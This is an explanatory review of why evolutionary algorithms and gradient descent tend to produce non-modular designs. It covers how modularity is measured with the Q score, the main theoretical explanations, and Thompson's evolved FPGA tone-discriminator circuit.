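# Why evolved and optimizer-generated designs tend to be non-modular

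## What makes a design modular, and how modularity is measured

Engineers usually build complicated things out of parts that they can design, test and replace one at a time. Living organisms are organized in a somewhat similar way, with separate organs and cell types. But automatic search methods, which improve a design by trying changes and keeping the ones that help, often produce designs that work but whose parts all depend on one another. Biologists and engineers have spent decades asking why this happens, how general it is and what prevents it.

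A small pattern-recognition task called the "retina problem" illustrates the contrast. The input is an image of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, each either on or off. Certain patterns on the left count as an "object", and slightly different patterns count as one on the right. A network has to answer yes if there is an object on both sides, and no otherwise. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) used this problem as its main test, and *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) lists several earlier studies that did the same, going back to work by Kashtan and Alon in 2005. Part of its appeal is that there are only 256 possible images, so an experimenter can check a candidate network on all of them.

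A person would probably solve it with two detectors, one for the four left pixels and one for the four right pixels, and a final unit that combines their outputs. If the question later changes from "both sides" to "either side", only the final unit has to change. If the network gets left-hand patterns wrong, the fault is in the left detector or the final unit.

Now suppose that every intermediate unit reads pixels from both sides, and that the correct answer appears only when the last unit adds up their outputs. Such a network can also get 256 out of 256. But no single unit indicates whether there is an object on the left, and adjusting a unit to correct errors on the left-hand patterns will probably cause errors on the right-hand ones. Evolution experiments that keep the goal fixed tend to produce networks like this one.

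### The basic terms

A *module* is a group of parts that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest of the design. Biologists use much the same criterion, according to *Varieties of Modules* (Winther, 2001), a review of how the word is used in their field. An *interface* is the limited set of connections through which modules are meant to affect each other. In the two-detector network, it consists of two connections, each carrying a yes or a no. An *entangled design* spreads its functions over many interacting parts, so nobody can understand or change one part alone.

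How neatly a task divides depends on how much information has to cross the interface between its parts. Clune and colleagues also tried a variant of the retina problem in which the network had to determine whether any four pixels were on. They classed it as non-modular because the answer needs information from all eight inputs. Each half could still count its own pixels, but it would then have to pass on a number from 0 to 4, whereas each detector in the original problem only had to pass on a single bit. Divisibility is therefore a matter of degree, and the retina problem is among the more neatly divisible tasks.

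*Structural modularity* is modularity visible in the pattern of connections. *Functional modularity* means that each group of parts does its own identifiable subtask. The two are easy to confuse, and Winther warns against doing so, because a part of an organism may have no functional role, one, or several. Insect and vertebrate eyes do the same job with quite different structures.

Clune and colleagues measured structural and functional modularity separately. For structure, they scored how modular the wiring was. For function, they split each network into the two parts that gave the best wiring score, then checked whether the left and right pixels were in different parts. They also looked for pairs of units in which one unit's output always matched the correct answer for the left pixels and the other's always matched the correct answer for the right.

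These designs come from two main kinds of search. One is the *evolutionary algorithm*, which repeatedly copies and mutates candidate designs and selects among them by a score called *fitness*. In the retina experiments, fitness was the percentage of the 256 images that a network classified correctly, and each run evolved a population of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. A mutation might add a connection, remove one, or raise or lower a connection's strength by a step.

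The search varies a network's *encoding*, the written form of its design, rather than a diagram of it. Here the encoding is a list of 129 small whole numbers, 106 for possible connection strengths and 23 for thresholds. Each number can take five values, which gives about 10^90 possible networks. Nothing in the list marks off a left half and a right half of the network.

*Gradient descent* trains modern neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by adjustable connection strengths called weights. It repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the network's error. It computes which way to move every weight at once, whereas an evolutionary algorithm makes random changes and keeps those that improve the result.

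### The Q score

Most studies of structural modularity rely on a single number, Q, which Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, proposed as a way to decide how many groups a network falls into. It treats the design as a graph, meaning a set of nodes with connections between some pairs of them. Divide the nodes into groups in any way you like. Then

Q = Σ [ l_s/L − (d_s/2L)² ]

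where the sum runs over the groups and

- L is the number of connections in the whole network,
- l_s is the number of connections with both ends inside group s,
- d_s is the sum, over the nodes in group s, of how many connections each node has. A connection inside the group therefore adds two to d_s, and a connection that leaves the group adds one.

The first term is the share of all connections that lie inside the group. The second is roughly the share that would lie there by chance. If we cut every connection in the middle and rejoin the 2L loose ends at random, the chance that both ends of a new connection belong to group s is about (d_s/2L)², because a fraction d_s/2L of the ends belongs to that group. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, call the two terms the "edge contribution" and the "degree tax".

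Suppose a network has six nodes arranged as two triangles, with one extra connection joining a corner of each. It has seven connections, so L = 7. If each triangle is a group, each has three internal connections, so l_s = 3. Two of its nodes have two connections and the third has three, so d_s = 7. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.43 − 0.25 = 0.18, and the total is Q ≈ 0.36.

Other divisions score lower. Moving one of the bridging corners into the wrong group drops the score to about 0.12, and putting all six nodes into one group gives exactly 0. The Q of a network is the score of its best division. Finding that division exactly is infeasible for large networks, so programs approximate it.

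### What counts as a high score

With k groups, Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/k. The maximum for two groups is therefore 0.5, which the two triangles would reach without the bridge. For larger networks, *Fast algorithm for detecting community structure in networks* gave a rule of thumb that values above about 0.3 appear to indicate real groups.

That rule is unreliable because a network with many nodes can be divided in an astronomical number of ways, and some division will always fit the clumps that random wiring produces by chance. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* showed that random graphs score high for this reason. In one example from *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014), a search found a division scoring 0.391 in a graph with no real groups, which is higher than the score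 for the two triangles. Sparse random networks can score even higher. If every node has exactly three connections and the wiring is otherwise random, McDiarmid and Skerman report that Q for a large network almost certainly lies between 0.667 and 0.790.

The maximum Q also tends to rise as a network gains nodes and modules, as Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) showed in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*. They concluded that raw values should probably not be compared across different networks. The Q values of an evolved network with 20 nodes and another with 200 are therefore not on the same scale.

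Many evolution experiments therefore use a rescaled score:

Qm = (Q_real − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand)

Q_real is the score of the network under study, Q_rand is the average score of comparable random networks, and Q_max is the score of the most modular comparable network. A Qm of 0 means the network is no more modular than chance, and a Qm of 1 means it is as modular as a comparable network can be. A negative Qm means it is less modular than chance.

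Rescaling can substantially change how modular a network appears. Suppose "comparable" means that the six nodes keep the same numbers of connections as in the triangle example, with at most one connection between any pair. Every other way of wiring them has at least two connections crossing any split, and none reaches the triangles' Q of 0.36, so the two triangles have a Qm of 1. The large random network has a Q of around 0.7 and a Qm near 0. Because Qm depends on what the experimenter counts as comparable, a reader needs to know that choice before comparing Qm values from two papers.

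### What the scores miss

Some of the trouble comes from Q's resolution limit. In a large enough network, Q can be higher when small groups that anyone would call separate are merged. By the condition that McDiarmid and Skerman give, if the two bridged triangles are a free-standing piece of a design with 25 or more connections, the best division puts them in one module. The triangles are the same as before, but the connection between them is more surprising in a larger design.

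Good and colleagues found that many different divisions of a network can score close to the maximum Q, which is a second weakness of the measure. In a network of 20 sparsely joined modules of similar size, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 0.005, and at least 2^19 (about half a million) divisions are near-optimal. In the metabolic networks they examined, high-scoring divisions differed even in their largest modules. A high Q is therefore better evidence that a network can be divided into modules than that any particular division is correct.

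The deeper objection is that a neural network has to be turned into a graph before its modularity can be measured, and there are several ways to do so. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) uses the absolute values of the weights, which discards whether a connection excites or inhibits. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) bases its connections on the measured influence of one internal feature on another, and describes its own modularity score as an approximation. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes two Qs for the same network, one from its weights and one from the correlations between its units' activity. Two units that never exchange a signal will still correlate if they respond to the same input.

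Connections can also cancel each other out. Suppose unit A feeds two identical units, B and C, which feed unit D with weights of +1 and −1. The graph contains two strong paths from A to D, but A has no effect on D through them. Similarly, if a unit's threshold is so high that it never switches on, its connections count in the graph but have no effect. The graph can also miss interactions in physical devices, where parts can affect each other with no drawn connection between them, as happened in circuits evolved on real chips.

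Even a graph that tracked influence perfectly would describe only structure, which is a weak guide to function. Béna and Goodman (2021) demonstrate this clearly in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*. They built a network from two densely wired halves of 100 units each and showed each half its own handwritten digit. The network had to return one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half could therefore specialize completely in reading its own digit and receive only one bit from the other half.

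The experimenters set the number of cross-connections themselves, which fixed Q, and then measured specialization in three ways:

- retraining only a small output stage, to see which digit each half could name,
- searching for the weights that mattered most for each digit,
- checking how far each half's activity stayed the same while only the other digit changed.

At Q = 0.35, about the score of the two triangles, the networks showed little or no specialization. On two of the three measures, specialization began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when less than 1% of the possible cross-connections were present. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, again found only weak specialization at Q above 0.4 in a later version with smaller halves. These are toy networks, and other designs may behave differently, but the results show that a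 fairly high Q is not enough to establish that a network has functional modules.

There is no agreed functional measure of modularity. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* calls the definition and measurement of modularity in neural networks an open problem, and notes that units can be grouped by what they respond to or by what they affect downstream. The most direct test is probably to damage or alter one group and see whether performance drops on only one subtask.

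### Non-modular is not the same as hard to understand

Non-modularity and incomprehensibility can each occur without the other, though people often treat them as one complaint. For example, in the variant task of saying whether at least four of the eight pixels are on, a single unit can add up all eight pixels and compare the total with four. Its graph is a hub with eight spokes, for which Q is exactly 0. This design can't be divided into modules, but it is easy to understand.

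A design can also have a high Q and still be hard to understand. If two dense tangles are sealed off from each other, Q will be close to its maximum for two groups, but each tangle will be as obscure as before. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) found a milder version of this in image classifiers and language models trained with an extra reward for keeping their weights inside separate clusters. The clusters were no more specialized by task than those of ordinarily trained networks. In the image classifiers, the circuits (the sets of units that matter for a given answer) did get smaller, which leaves an investigator less to search through.

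Much of the evidence cited about optimizer-made designs is that a competent engineer looked at one and could not explain it. That can happen because the design is entangled, but also because it is modular along lines the engineer did not think to look for, or merely large, unlabelled and unlike anything in the textbooks. To tell these apart, someone has to measure the connections against a fair random baseline, or change one part and see what else changes with it.

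## Theoretical explanations of non-modular designs

Researchers have offered four main explanations of why an optimizer would produce an entangled design for a task that splits into separate parts. Modular designs may perform worse. Entangled designs may be far more common among the designs that work. The encoding and the mutations may not bias the search towards modules. Or modules may help only when the goal changes, so a search with a fixed goal would not favour them.

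These explanations are compatible, and authors often combine them. For example, *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo et al., 2009) states that simulated evolution finds non-modular solutions because they are far more numerous than modular ones and usually better. But each explanation leads to a different prediction about what would restore modularity.

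### Modularity can cost performance

Let D be the set of all designs that a search could produce, and M the modular ones among them. Every design in M is also in D, so

max f over M ≤ max f over D

where f is performance. The best modular design can't beat the best design overall, but it will equal it whenever one of the best designs overall happens to be modular. The inequality alone therefore doesn't establish that modularity costs anything. It costs something only if interactions between the parts are useful.

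Suppose a device has two parts, each with one adjustable setting, x and y, and that its performance is

f(x, y) = x + y − (x² + y²)/2 + cxy

Turning up either setting helps at first and then hurts, and c is the strength of the interaction between the parts. With c = 0.5, the result depends on how the designer treats that interaction:

- Tuning both settings together gives x = y = 2 and a performance of 2.
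- Tuning each part as if the other were absent gives x = y = 1 and a performance of 1.5.
- Blocking the interaction removes the cxy term. The best settings are again x = y = 1, and performance is 1.

For any c between 0 and 1, the three results are 1/(1 − c), 1 + c and 1. At c = 0.1 they are 1.11, 1.10 and 1, so a designer who ignores the interaction loses almost nothing. At c = 0.9 they are 10, 1.9 and 1.

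Two teams can avoid some of this loss without merging the parts. If they tune separately at c = 0.5, then tell each other their settings and retune, both settings move to 1.5 and performance rises to 1.875. A second exchange raises it to about 1.97. This requires an interface that carries one number each way, which is still fairly modular.

When c is negative, the parts interfere with each other, as two chips might if each heated the other. At c = −0.5, joint tuning reaches only 0.67, while blocking the interaction still reaches 1. A search that can block the interaction would therefore find that the modular design is best. This explanation predicts entangled designs where interactions help and modular designs where they do harm.

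Human engineers know of a trade-off between modularity and performance. In 1995, Karl Ulrich advised companies to choose an integral (non-modular) architecture for the best overall performance and a modular one for variety and easy upgrades (cited in Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues, *The Value and Costs of Modularity*, 2004).

The inequality compares the best possible designs, but real searches usually stop before reaching them. Clune and colleagues point out that even if modularity lowers the best achievable performance, modular designs can still adapt faster, and even end up better, in a search of limited length. We should therefore expect modularity to reduce performance mainly when the optimizer is strong or runs for a long time.

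### Entangled solutions outnumber modular ones

Even if modular and entangled designs perform equally well, a search might end up with an entangled one because there are so many more of them.

The clearest version of this argument comes from Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*. Signals pass through two layers of connections, which the matrices B and A describe, and the goal is that the two layers together should have a given effect: AB = G. Let G be the identity matrix, so that each output should simply copy its own input. It is hard to think of a more modular task. But for any invertible matrix A, the choice B = A⁻¹ solves it perfectly. For instance,

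A = [(2, 1), (1, 1)] and B = [(1, −1), (−1, 2)]

multiply to give the identity. The first layer mixes the two signals and the second unmixes them. Among all the solutions, Friedlander and colleagues note, the modular ones have "measure zero", meaning that a solution picked at random has no chance of being exactly modular, much as a dart has no chance of landing exactly on a line with no width.

A real design only has to be nearly modular, which improves the odds, but not by much in a large system. Suppose connection strengths are random numbers between −1 and 1, and anything smaller than 0.1 in size counts as absent. A two-by-two matrix has two cross-connections, and both will be absent in one case out of 100. Ten signals in two groups of five have 50 cross-connections, and the chance that all are absent is 10⁻⁵⁰.

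The counting explanation also predicts that a search that starts from a modular design will lose its modules, even when losing them brings no gain in performance. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) describes a model by Orkun Soyer that fits this prediction. Regulatory pathways in the model became modular because they had to respond to two different signals, but the modularity was difficult to maintain because the population drifted towards non-modular pathways that were just as fit.

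A weakness of the argument is that it counts designs, whereas a search samples encodings, and many encodings may produce the same design. *Emergence* (2025), a review, quotes a finding by Johnston and colleagues that many biological encodings are exponentially biased towards designs with short descriptions, and that this may help modular assemblies to evolve. A design that repeats one module ten times has a much shorter description than an irregular design of the same size. How much this helps an artificial search depends on its encoding. The retina experiments encode a design as a plain list of numbers, which gets no shorter when the design repeats itself, so counting designs is probably a better guide there.

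### Encodings and mutations with no pull towards modules

A design with two modules of ten parts each has 90 possible connections inside the modules and 100 between them, so a connection added at random by mutation will cross the boundary slightly more than half the time. A design with ten modules of ten parts has 450 possible connections inside modules and 4,500 between them, so 91% of random additions will cross a boundary. These connections accumulate unless selection removes them.

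Modularity depends on the size of mutations as well as their location. Most simulations mutate a connection by adding a random number to its strength. An absent connection, which has a strength of zero, is then as likely to change as any other and soon becomes nonzero. Multiplying the strength by a random number instead changes weak connections only a little and leaves absent ones at zero. Using multiplicative mutations, Friedlander and colleagues evolved modular structures with a fixed modular goal.

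Other mutations copy whole groups of parts. Lorenz and colleagues review models in which a network grows by duplicating its parts, which then diverge. These networks become modular without selection for modularity, and some resemble the network of interacting proteins in yeast. But Lorenz and colleagues doubt that duplication fully explains modularity. Most of the proteins that regulate genes in the bacterium *E. coli* came from other organisms rather than from duplication, and growth without selection can't explain why modules would survive competition from better non-modular designs. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) quotes a similar view, that modularity needs both a mutational process that favours it and selection that reinforces it.

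This explanation predicts that changing the encoding or mutation rule can produce modules even when the goal stays the same. If designs were non-modular only because modularity reduces performance, such a change would not affect the result of a search that ran long enough to find the best design.

### A fixed goal does not reward adaptability

The two-detector retina network is easier to adapt to a new question than an entangled one, but if both get every image right, they have the same fitness. As long as the goal stays fixed, the difference in adaptability has no effect on which network the algorithm copies.

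Aircraft engines are a real example of such a hidden benefit. Brusoni and colleagues describe the three-shaft engine that Rolls-Royce launched in the early 1970s, in which each of three compressors has its own turbine and can run at its own best speed. The more usual two-shaft design ties more of these components together. Rolls-Royce scaled its design from 42,000 to 115,000 pounds of thrust. Two rival two-shaft families reached only 56,000 and 64,500 pounds, and their makers had to develop new engines for larger aircraft. The companies differed in other ways too, but a test at any single level of thrust would not have shown that the three-shaft design could be scaled further.

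*Quasispecies Theory for Evolution of Modularity* (Park, Niestemski and Deem, 2012) assumes that modular systems are fitter soon after the environment changes and that less modular ones are fitter in the long run, then works out the consequences mathematically. In one example, modularity emerged only if the environment changed at least once every 285 time steps or so. Because the theory assumes these fitness differences, it can't be evidence that they exist in real systems.

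Brusoni and colleagues' simulation results conflict with the simple version of this explanation. They simulated organizations competing to solve problems with many interacting decisions. In complex environments that never changed, organizations that divided the problem too finely had an advantage because they improved faster, even though they tended to get stuck on inferior solutions. In highly volatile environments, modular search was inefficient.

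The modules in this model are groups of decisions that an organization changes together, and a finely divided search need not produce a finely divided product. But the model shows how a fixed goal could favour modularity, because speed matters even under an unchanging goal if selection eliminates slow improvers before they can catch up. It is therefore more defensible to predict that modules will appear when successive goals share the same subtasks, and fade when the goals stop changing, than to claim that a fixed goal never rewards them. Simulations with varying goals test this prediction.

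### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon argued nearly the opposite, that complex systems that evolve should mostly consist of subsystems, because other kinds of systems take too long to arise.

Herbert Simon's argument uses a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. An interruption destroys only the subassembly he is working on.

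Suppose a watchmaker has a 1% chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus then finishes about 43 of every million watches he starts. Hora finishes about 90% of his subassemblies, though he needs 111 of them per watch (100 + 10 + 1).

Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch, but he combined the probabilities incorrectly. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of MIT course notes, gives a correct calculation. If p is the chance of an interruption, adding the last part takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker has to assemble all the earlier parts. It follows that an assembly of k parts takes on average

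S_k = [(1 − p)^(−k) − 1] / p

steps. For p = 0.01, Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps per watch and Hora needs 1,174, which is a ratio of 1,973. Simon's conclusion survives the correction easily.

Hora's advantage comes entirely from the work Tempus loses when the telephone interrupts him. Without interruptions, Tempus needs 1,000 minutes and Hora needs 1,110, because Hora also has to join his subassemblies (*Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses*, 2010). By the formula above, Tempus is faster whenever the chance of an interruption is below about 1 in 5,000 per part.

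Most optimizers don't lose work in this way. Evolutionary algorithms and gradient descent both have a complete design at every stage, and an evolutionary algorithm can discard a harmful mutant and keep its parent. These optimizers are more like a watchmaker who starts with a complete but inaccurate watch and keeps every change that makes it more accurate.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, treats both natural selection and gradient descent as searches that build on earlier progress, and calculates how much this helps. The task is to find a target phrase of L letters from an alphabet of b letters, where p is now the chance of getting a given letter right on one try. The expected number of rounds is

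- b^L if every round starts afresh,
- about L/p if correct letters stay but the search must find them in one fixed order,
- about (ln L)/p if correct letters stay and the order is free.

Finding a 23-letter phrase at one guess per second takes about 10²⁵ years if every guess starts afresh, but about ten minutes if each guess keeps the correct letters, even when the letters must be found in a fixed order. In *There's plenty of time for evolution*, Wilf and Ewens (2010) proved that a search that keeps correct letters needs only around 400 rounds to find a sequence of 20,000 positions with 40 possible letters at each.

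Simon himself gave the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by guesswork would take about 50 billion billion trials, but if each dial clicked at the right setting, about 500 would be enough. He concluded that signs of progress help a problem-solver in the same way that stable subassemblies help evolution. If so, subassemblies are only one way to preserve progress, and an optimizer already has another if its score indicates when it is getting closer to a solution.

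Step-by-step search can work without modules even when parts interact, although phrases and clicking safes are arguably unusually easy cases because each letter or dial is right or wrong regardless of the others. In the two-part device with c = 0.5 and both settings at zero, raising x to 1 lifts performance from 0 to 0.5, and then raising y to 1.5 lifts it to 1.625. Further alternating steps each improve performance and bring it closer to the joint optimum of 2.

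The parable applies better when the score improves only if several parts change at once, as with a safe that doesn't click. Dividing the problem then reduces the number of things that have to be right at once. The parable also applies when copying is unreliable. If every part of a 1,000-part design has a 1% chance of changing each time the algorithm copies it, a copy stays intact about 43 times in a million, which is Tempus's success rate. Arthur uses the term "error threshold" for the mutation rate above which progress no longer accumulates. An algorithm can avoid the problem by mutating less or by carrying its best design forward unchanged.

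People also use modules for reasons unrelated to interruptions. Saltzer gives the example of internet names, whose hierarchy lets one authority delegate to a university the job of naming its own computers. An optimizer that adjusts the whole design at once gets no such benefit from dividing the work.

### Wentworth's environment-matching view

Simon accepted that nearly separable systems are "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems, yet they are common in nature. There must be another reason they are common if the need to protect unfinished work doesn't explain it.

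Organisms are modular at many scales, while genetic algorithms produce messy designs. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that this difference arises because natural environments vary in modular ways. Food sources, terrain and temperature can change somewhat independently, and organisms have somewhat independent systems for dealing with them. In Wentworth's view, a system that evolves or learns under such conditions comes to mirror the structure of its environment. Parts of the problem that vary a lot should end up in separate modules, while parts that never vary may stay tangled together.

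Wentworth extends this to machine learning. He expects trained neural networks to have modular internal structures that people can interpret, at least if they know the training environment. He is therefore more optimistic than the four explanations would suggest. On his account, optimizers produce entangled designs because experimenters give them a single narrow goal, unlike anything organisms face. He also says the view needs a more formal and general model.

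### The linear model of 2009

The 2009 paper by Kashtan and colleagues contains a simple formal model of this kind. The design is a matrix A that turns a list of inputs v into a list of outputs Av. A goal consists of one or more inputs, each with a desired output u. If V collects the inputs and U the desired outputs, fitness is

F(A) = F₀ − ε‖A‖² − ‖AV − U‖²

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The last term penalizes wrong outputs. The middle term is a small cost on the strength of connections, with ε much less than 1. The design improves by hill-climbing: each entry of A changes at a rate proportional to the slope of F.

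The smallest example has two inputs and two outputs, and Goal 1 requires the input (1, 1) to give the output (1, 1). In the modular solution, A is the identity matrix, so each output depends only on its own input. The entries a and b in the first row of A set how strongly the first output depends on each input. Any pair with a + b = 1 gives the right answer, so the solutions for this row form a line, and the modular solution (1, 0) is only one point on it.

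The connection cost determines which point is best. The squared entries of the first row add up to 1 for the modular matrix, (1, 0), and ½ for the entangled one, (½, ½). The second row adds the same amounts, so the total cost is 2ε for the modular matrix and about ε for the entangled one. With a fixed goal, the best design therefore makes both outputs depend equally on both inputs.

The search reaches the line quickly, at a rate of 2(2 + ε), and then moves along it at a rate of 2ε, which is about 200 times slower for ε = 0.01. A search that starts from the modular matrix moves away from it at the same slow rate, so modularity decays over a time of order 1/ε.

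Now suppose the goal alternates between goal 1 and goal 2. Goal 2 requires the input (1, −1) to give the output (1, −1), so the first row must satisfy a − b = 1. This line crosses the line for goal 1 only at (1, 0). A search that starts at (0, 0) moves to about (½, ½) under goal 1, then to about (1, 0) after the switch to goal 2. The design then satisfies both goals, so further switches barely move it.

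The algebra for fast switching shows the same thing. If each goal applies half the time, the part of the average fitness that depends on a and b is

−ε(a² + b²) − (a − 1)² − b²

The second goal turns a flat ridge into a peak at b = 0 and a = 1/(1 + ε). The cross-connection b disappears, and the search no longer has a direction in which it moves slowly. Kashtan and colleagues prove that this also works for larger matrices if the goals share a modular solution and together contain enough independent examples to determine it uniquely.

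Alternating between goals moves a design towards whatever the goals have in common, so modules appear only if the experimenter has built them into the goals. When Kashtan and colleagues alternated between random goals with no solution in common, the search did badly on both. When the goals happened to share a non-modular solution, the search quickly converged on it.

The argument that a fixed goal disfavours modules rests on two further assumptions. The first is the squared cost, which favours many weak connections over a few strong ones. Kashtan and colleagues report similar conclusions for other costs, including the sum of absolute values, but in the two-by-two example that sum is 1 for both (1, 0) and (½, ½), so it favours neither. The second assumption is that each goal leaves some of the matrix undetermined. If a fixed goal included both examples from the start, only the modular matrix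 would satisfy it exactly, and alternating between goals would add nothing.

The model is also simpler than the simulations that inspired it. It has no local peaks where a search could get stuck. Because it is linear, one matrix can satisfy both goals at once, whereas a logic circuit that has to compute AND in one period and OR in the next must change at every switch. Kashtan and colleagues come closer to the circuit case by using goals whose modular solutions differ slightly. The design then becomes modular and shifts between the two solutions, as long as the goals switch slowly enough for it to adapt but too quickly for it to drift back towards a non-modular design.

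The model's most important simplification for Wentworth's view is that it has only one layer. The matrix A is both the wiring and the behaviour, so enough varied examples will determine both. With two layers, as in the problem AB = G, even a complete set of examples determines only the product. If G is the identity, B can rotate the signals by any angle and A can rotate them back, and the squared connection cost is exactly the same as for two identity matrices. The network's behaviour would then match the modular structure of its environment perfectly, even though its wiring was entangled. For the wiring to be modular too, something else has to favour modular wiring, such as a different connection cost or a bias in how the search makes changes.

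## Circuits evolved on physical chips

In the linear model, one part of a design can affect another only through an entry in a matrix. In a real device, parts can also affect each other through heat, stray electric fields and a shared power supply. Simulations usually leave these effects out, but a search that tests its candidates on real hardware can come to depend on them, as happened in several experiments.

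### Thompson's tone discriminator

Adrian Thompson's 1996 paper *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the best-known case, in which an evolutionary algorithm at the University of Sussex configured part of a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells with a memory whose bits determine what each cell computes and how it connects to its neighbours. Writing new bits to the memory changes the circuit.

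Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of a 64 × 64 grid of cells. Each cell connected only to its four nearest neighbours. It could compute any logical function of two inputs and also pass a neighbour's signal straight through. Each cell was described by 18 bits, so the full encoding had 1,800 bits and about 10^542 possible configurations.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. Its output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Thompson provided neither a clock nor timing components, either of which would have made the task easy. A cell passes on a signal in less than five billionths of a second, while the 1 kHz wave takes a thousandth of a second to repeat, more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

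The algorithm started with 50 random strings. It scored each string by using it to configure the chip, then feeding in ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. Fitness was essentially the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from recombining and mutating the better strings, with an average of 2.7 mutations per string. Each test took about five seconds, and the full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

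The search's success depended heavily on how circuits were scored. Earlier searches, which scored only whether the output was above or below the chip's logic threshold, failed. Scoring by average voltage rewards small improvements, as the clicking dials do in Simon's example of the safe. Thompson also had to calibrate the score so that a circuit that just copied its input to its output scored zero, because otherwise the search got stuck on such circuits.

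The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 650, the best circuit's output stayed mostly high for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz tone. Around generation 2,550, the output waveforms would have looked absurd to a digital designer. The cells are amplifiers that act as logic gates only if the designer follows certain rules, and the algorithm had no such rules. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100.

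### Finding the cells that mattered

Thompson began the analysis by tracing every path to the output and discarding the cells and wires that were on none of them, which left about half.

A program then tested which cells contributed to the behaviour. It picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and measured the circuit's fitness again. If fitness fell, it released the cell; otherwise it left the clamp in place. It repeated this with other cells. These tests were longer than those used during evolution, but they still missed some small effects. Clamping any one of several cells in one corner made too little difference to detect, but clamping all of them noticeably harmed performance. Thompson settled those cases by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to see whether a new clamp caused occasional spikes.

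Only 32 of the 100 cells affected the circuit's performance. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output, so the first step of the analysis had already discarded them, but clamping them to a fixed value still made the circuit perform worse.

Thompson reported that clamping one of the unconnected cells in the top-left corner caused only unwanted pulses or a slight delay when the tone changed. Clamping the one at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit. That cell's computed output was not connected to anything, but two of the circuit's active connections passed through the cell. Retellings of the experiment sometimes overstate these results by saying that the circuit stopped working without the unconnected cells.

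Thompson thought the unconnected cells probably interacted with their immediate neighbours. He suggested they might have done so through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but the experiment did not establish either.

### How the circuit works

Thompson and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, later redrew the circuit's active cells as a logic diagram and divided it into three parts. Parts A and B contain feedback loops, and part C is a loop that holds the output steady.

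Whenever the input is high, the logic breaks the loops in A and B, and both parts settle into a fixed state within 20 billionths of a second. The input stays high for 500 millionths of a second for a 1 kHz tone and 50 millionths for a 10 kHz tone. The circuit appears inactive for almost all of that time. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the input drops, the output is correct for the length of the pulse that just ended.

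Something must therefore record how long the pulse lasted. Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity during the pulse and found none:

- power consumption fell to its resting level,
- signals taken from each feedback loop showed no change,
- a detector for extremely brief pulses did not trigger.

They also simulated the circuit and built a copy from separate small chips, but neither could tell the tones apart. Their best guess was that some stray capacitance in the original chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

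The researchers had more success explaining the unconnected cells, which all lie on or beside the paths that carry signals from part A to parts B and C, where the exact delays are crucial. Changing those delays in the simulation caused faults similar to those from clamping the cells, so the cells probably fine-tune the delays, though how they physically do this is unknown.

Thompson and Layzell also thought, based on their analysis, that the circuit was very unlikely to develop a fault after running normally for a long time, because every high input returns it to the same stable state. They didn't need to know how the timing mechanism worked to conclude this.

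### How modular the circuit is

Thompson wrote that the circuit's lack of modularity was unsurprising because the encoding wasn't biased towards modularity. Thompson offered this encoding explanation as a comment on one result, and didn't repeat the run with an encoding that favoured modules.

The judgement that the circuit lacked modules came from looking at its wiring diagram. A Q score alone would not have been enough, because a grid that connects only neighbouring cells can have a high Q for that reason alone. If all 100 cells were connected to all their neighbours, the grid would have 180 connections, and cutting it into four quarters would leave 160 of them inside a quarter. Q would then be at least 0.89 − 0.25 = 0.64. A fair test would compare the evolved circuit's Q with that of random circuits on the same grid.

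The later analysis suggests that the circuit has some functional modularity. Part A responds to the length of the pulse, while B and C convert that response into a steady output. But the parts are not cleanly separated, because B and C rely on precise delays in the signals from A, and all three interact just after each pulse. An engineer who replaced part A with another timer would probably have to retune the rest.

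Thompson argued more broadly that engineers divide a circuit into parts and restrict the interactions between them because they could not otherwise understand it. A search that is scored only on the behaviour of the whole circuit doesn't need those restrictions, so it can use the interactions. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that the evolved circuit took up much less silicon than a human design would, but granted that a genius might prove otherwise. If that claim is right, the restrictions make circuits larger. But Thompson did not evolve a modular circuit for the same task, so the experiment doesn't show how much modularity reduces performance.

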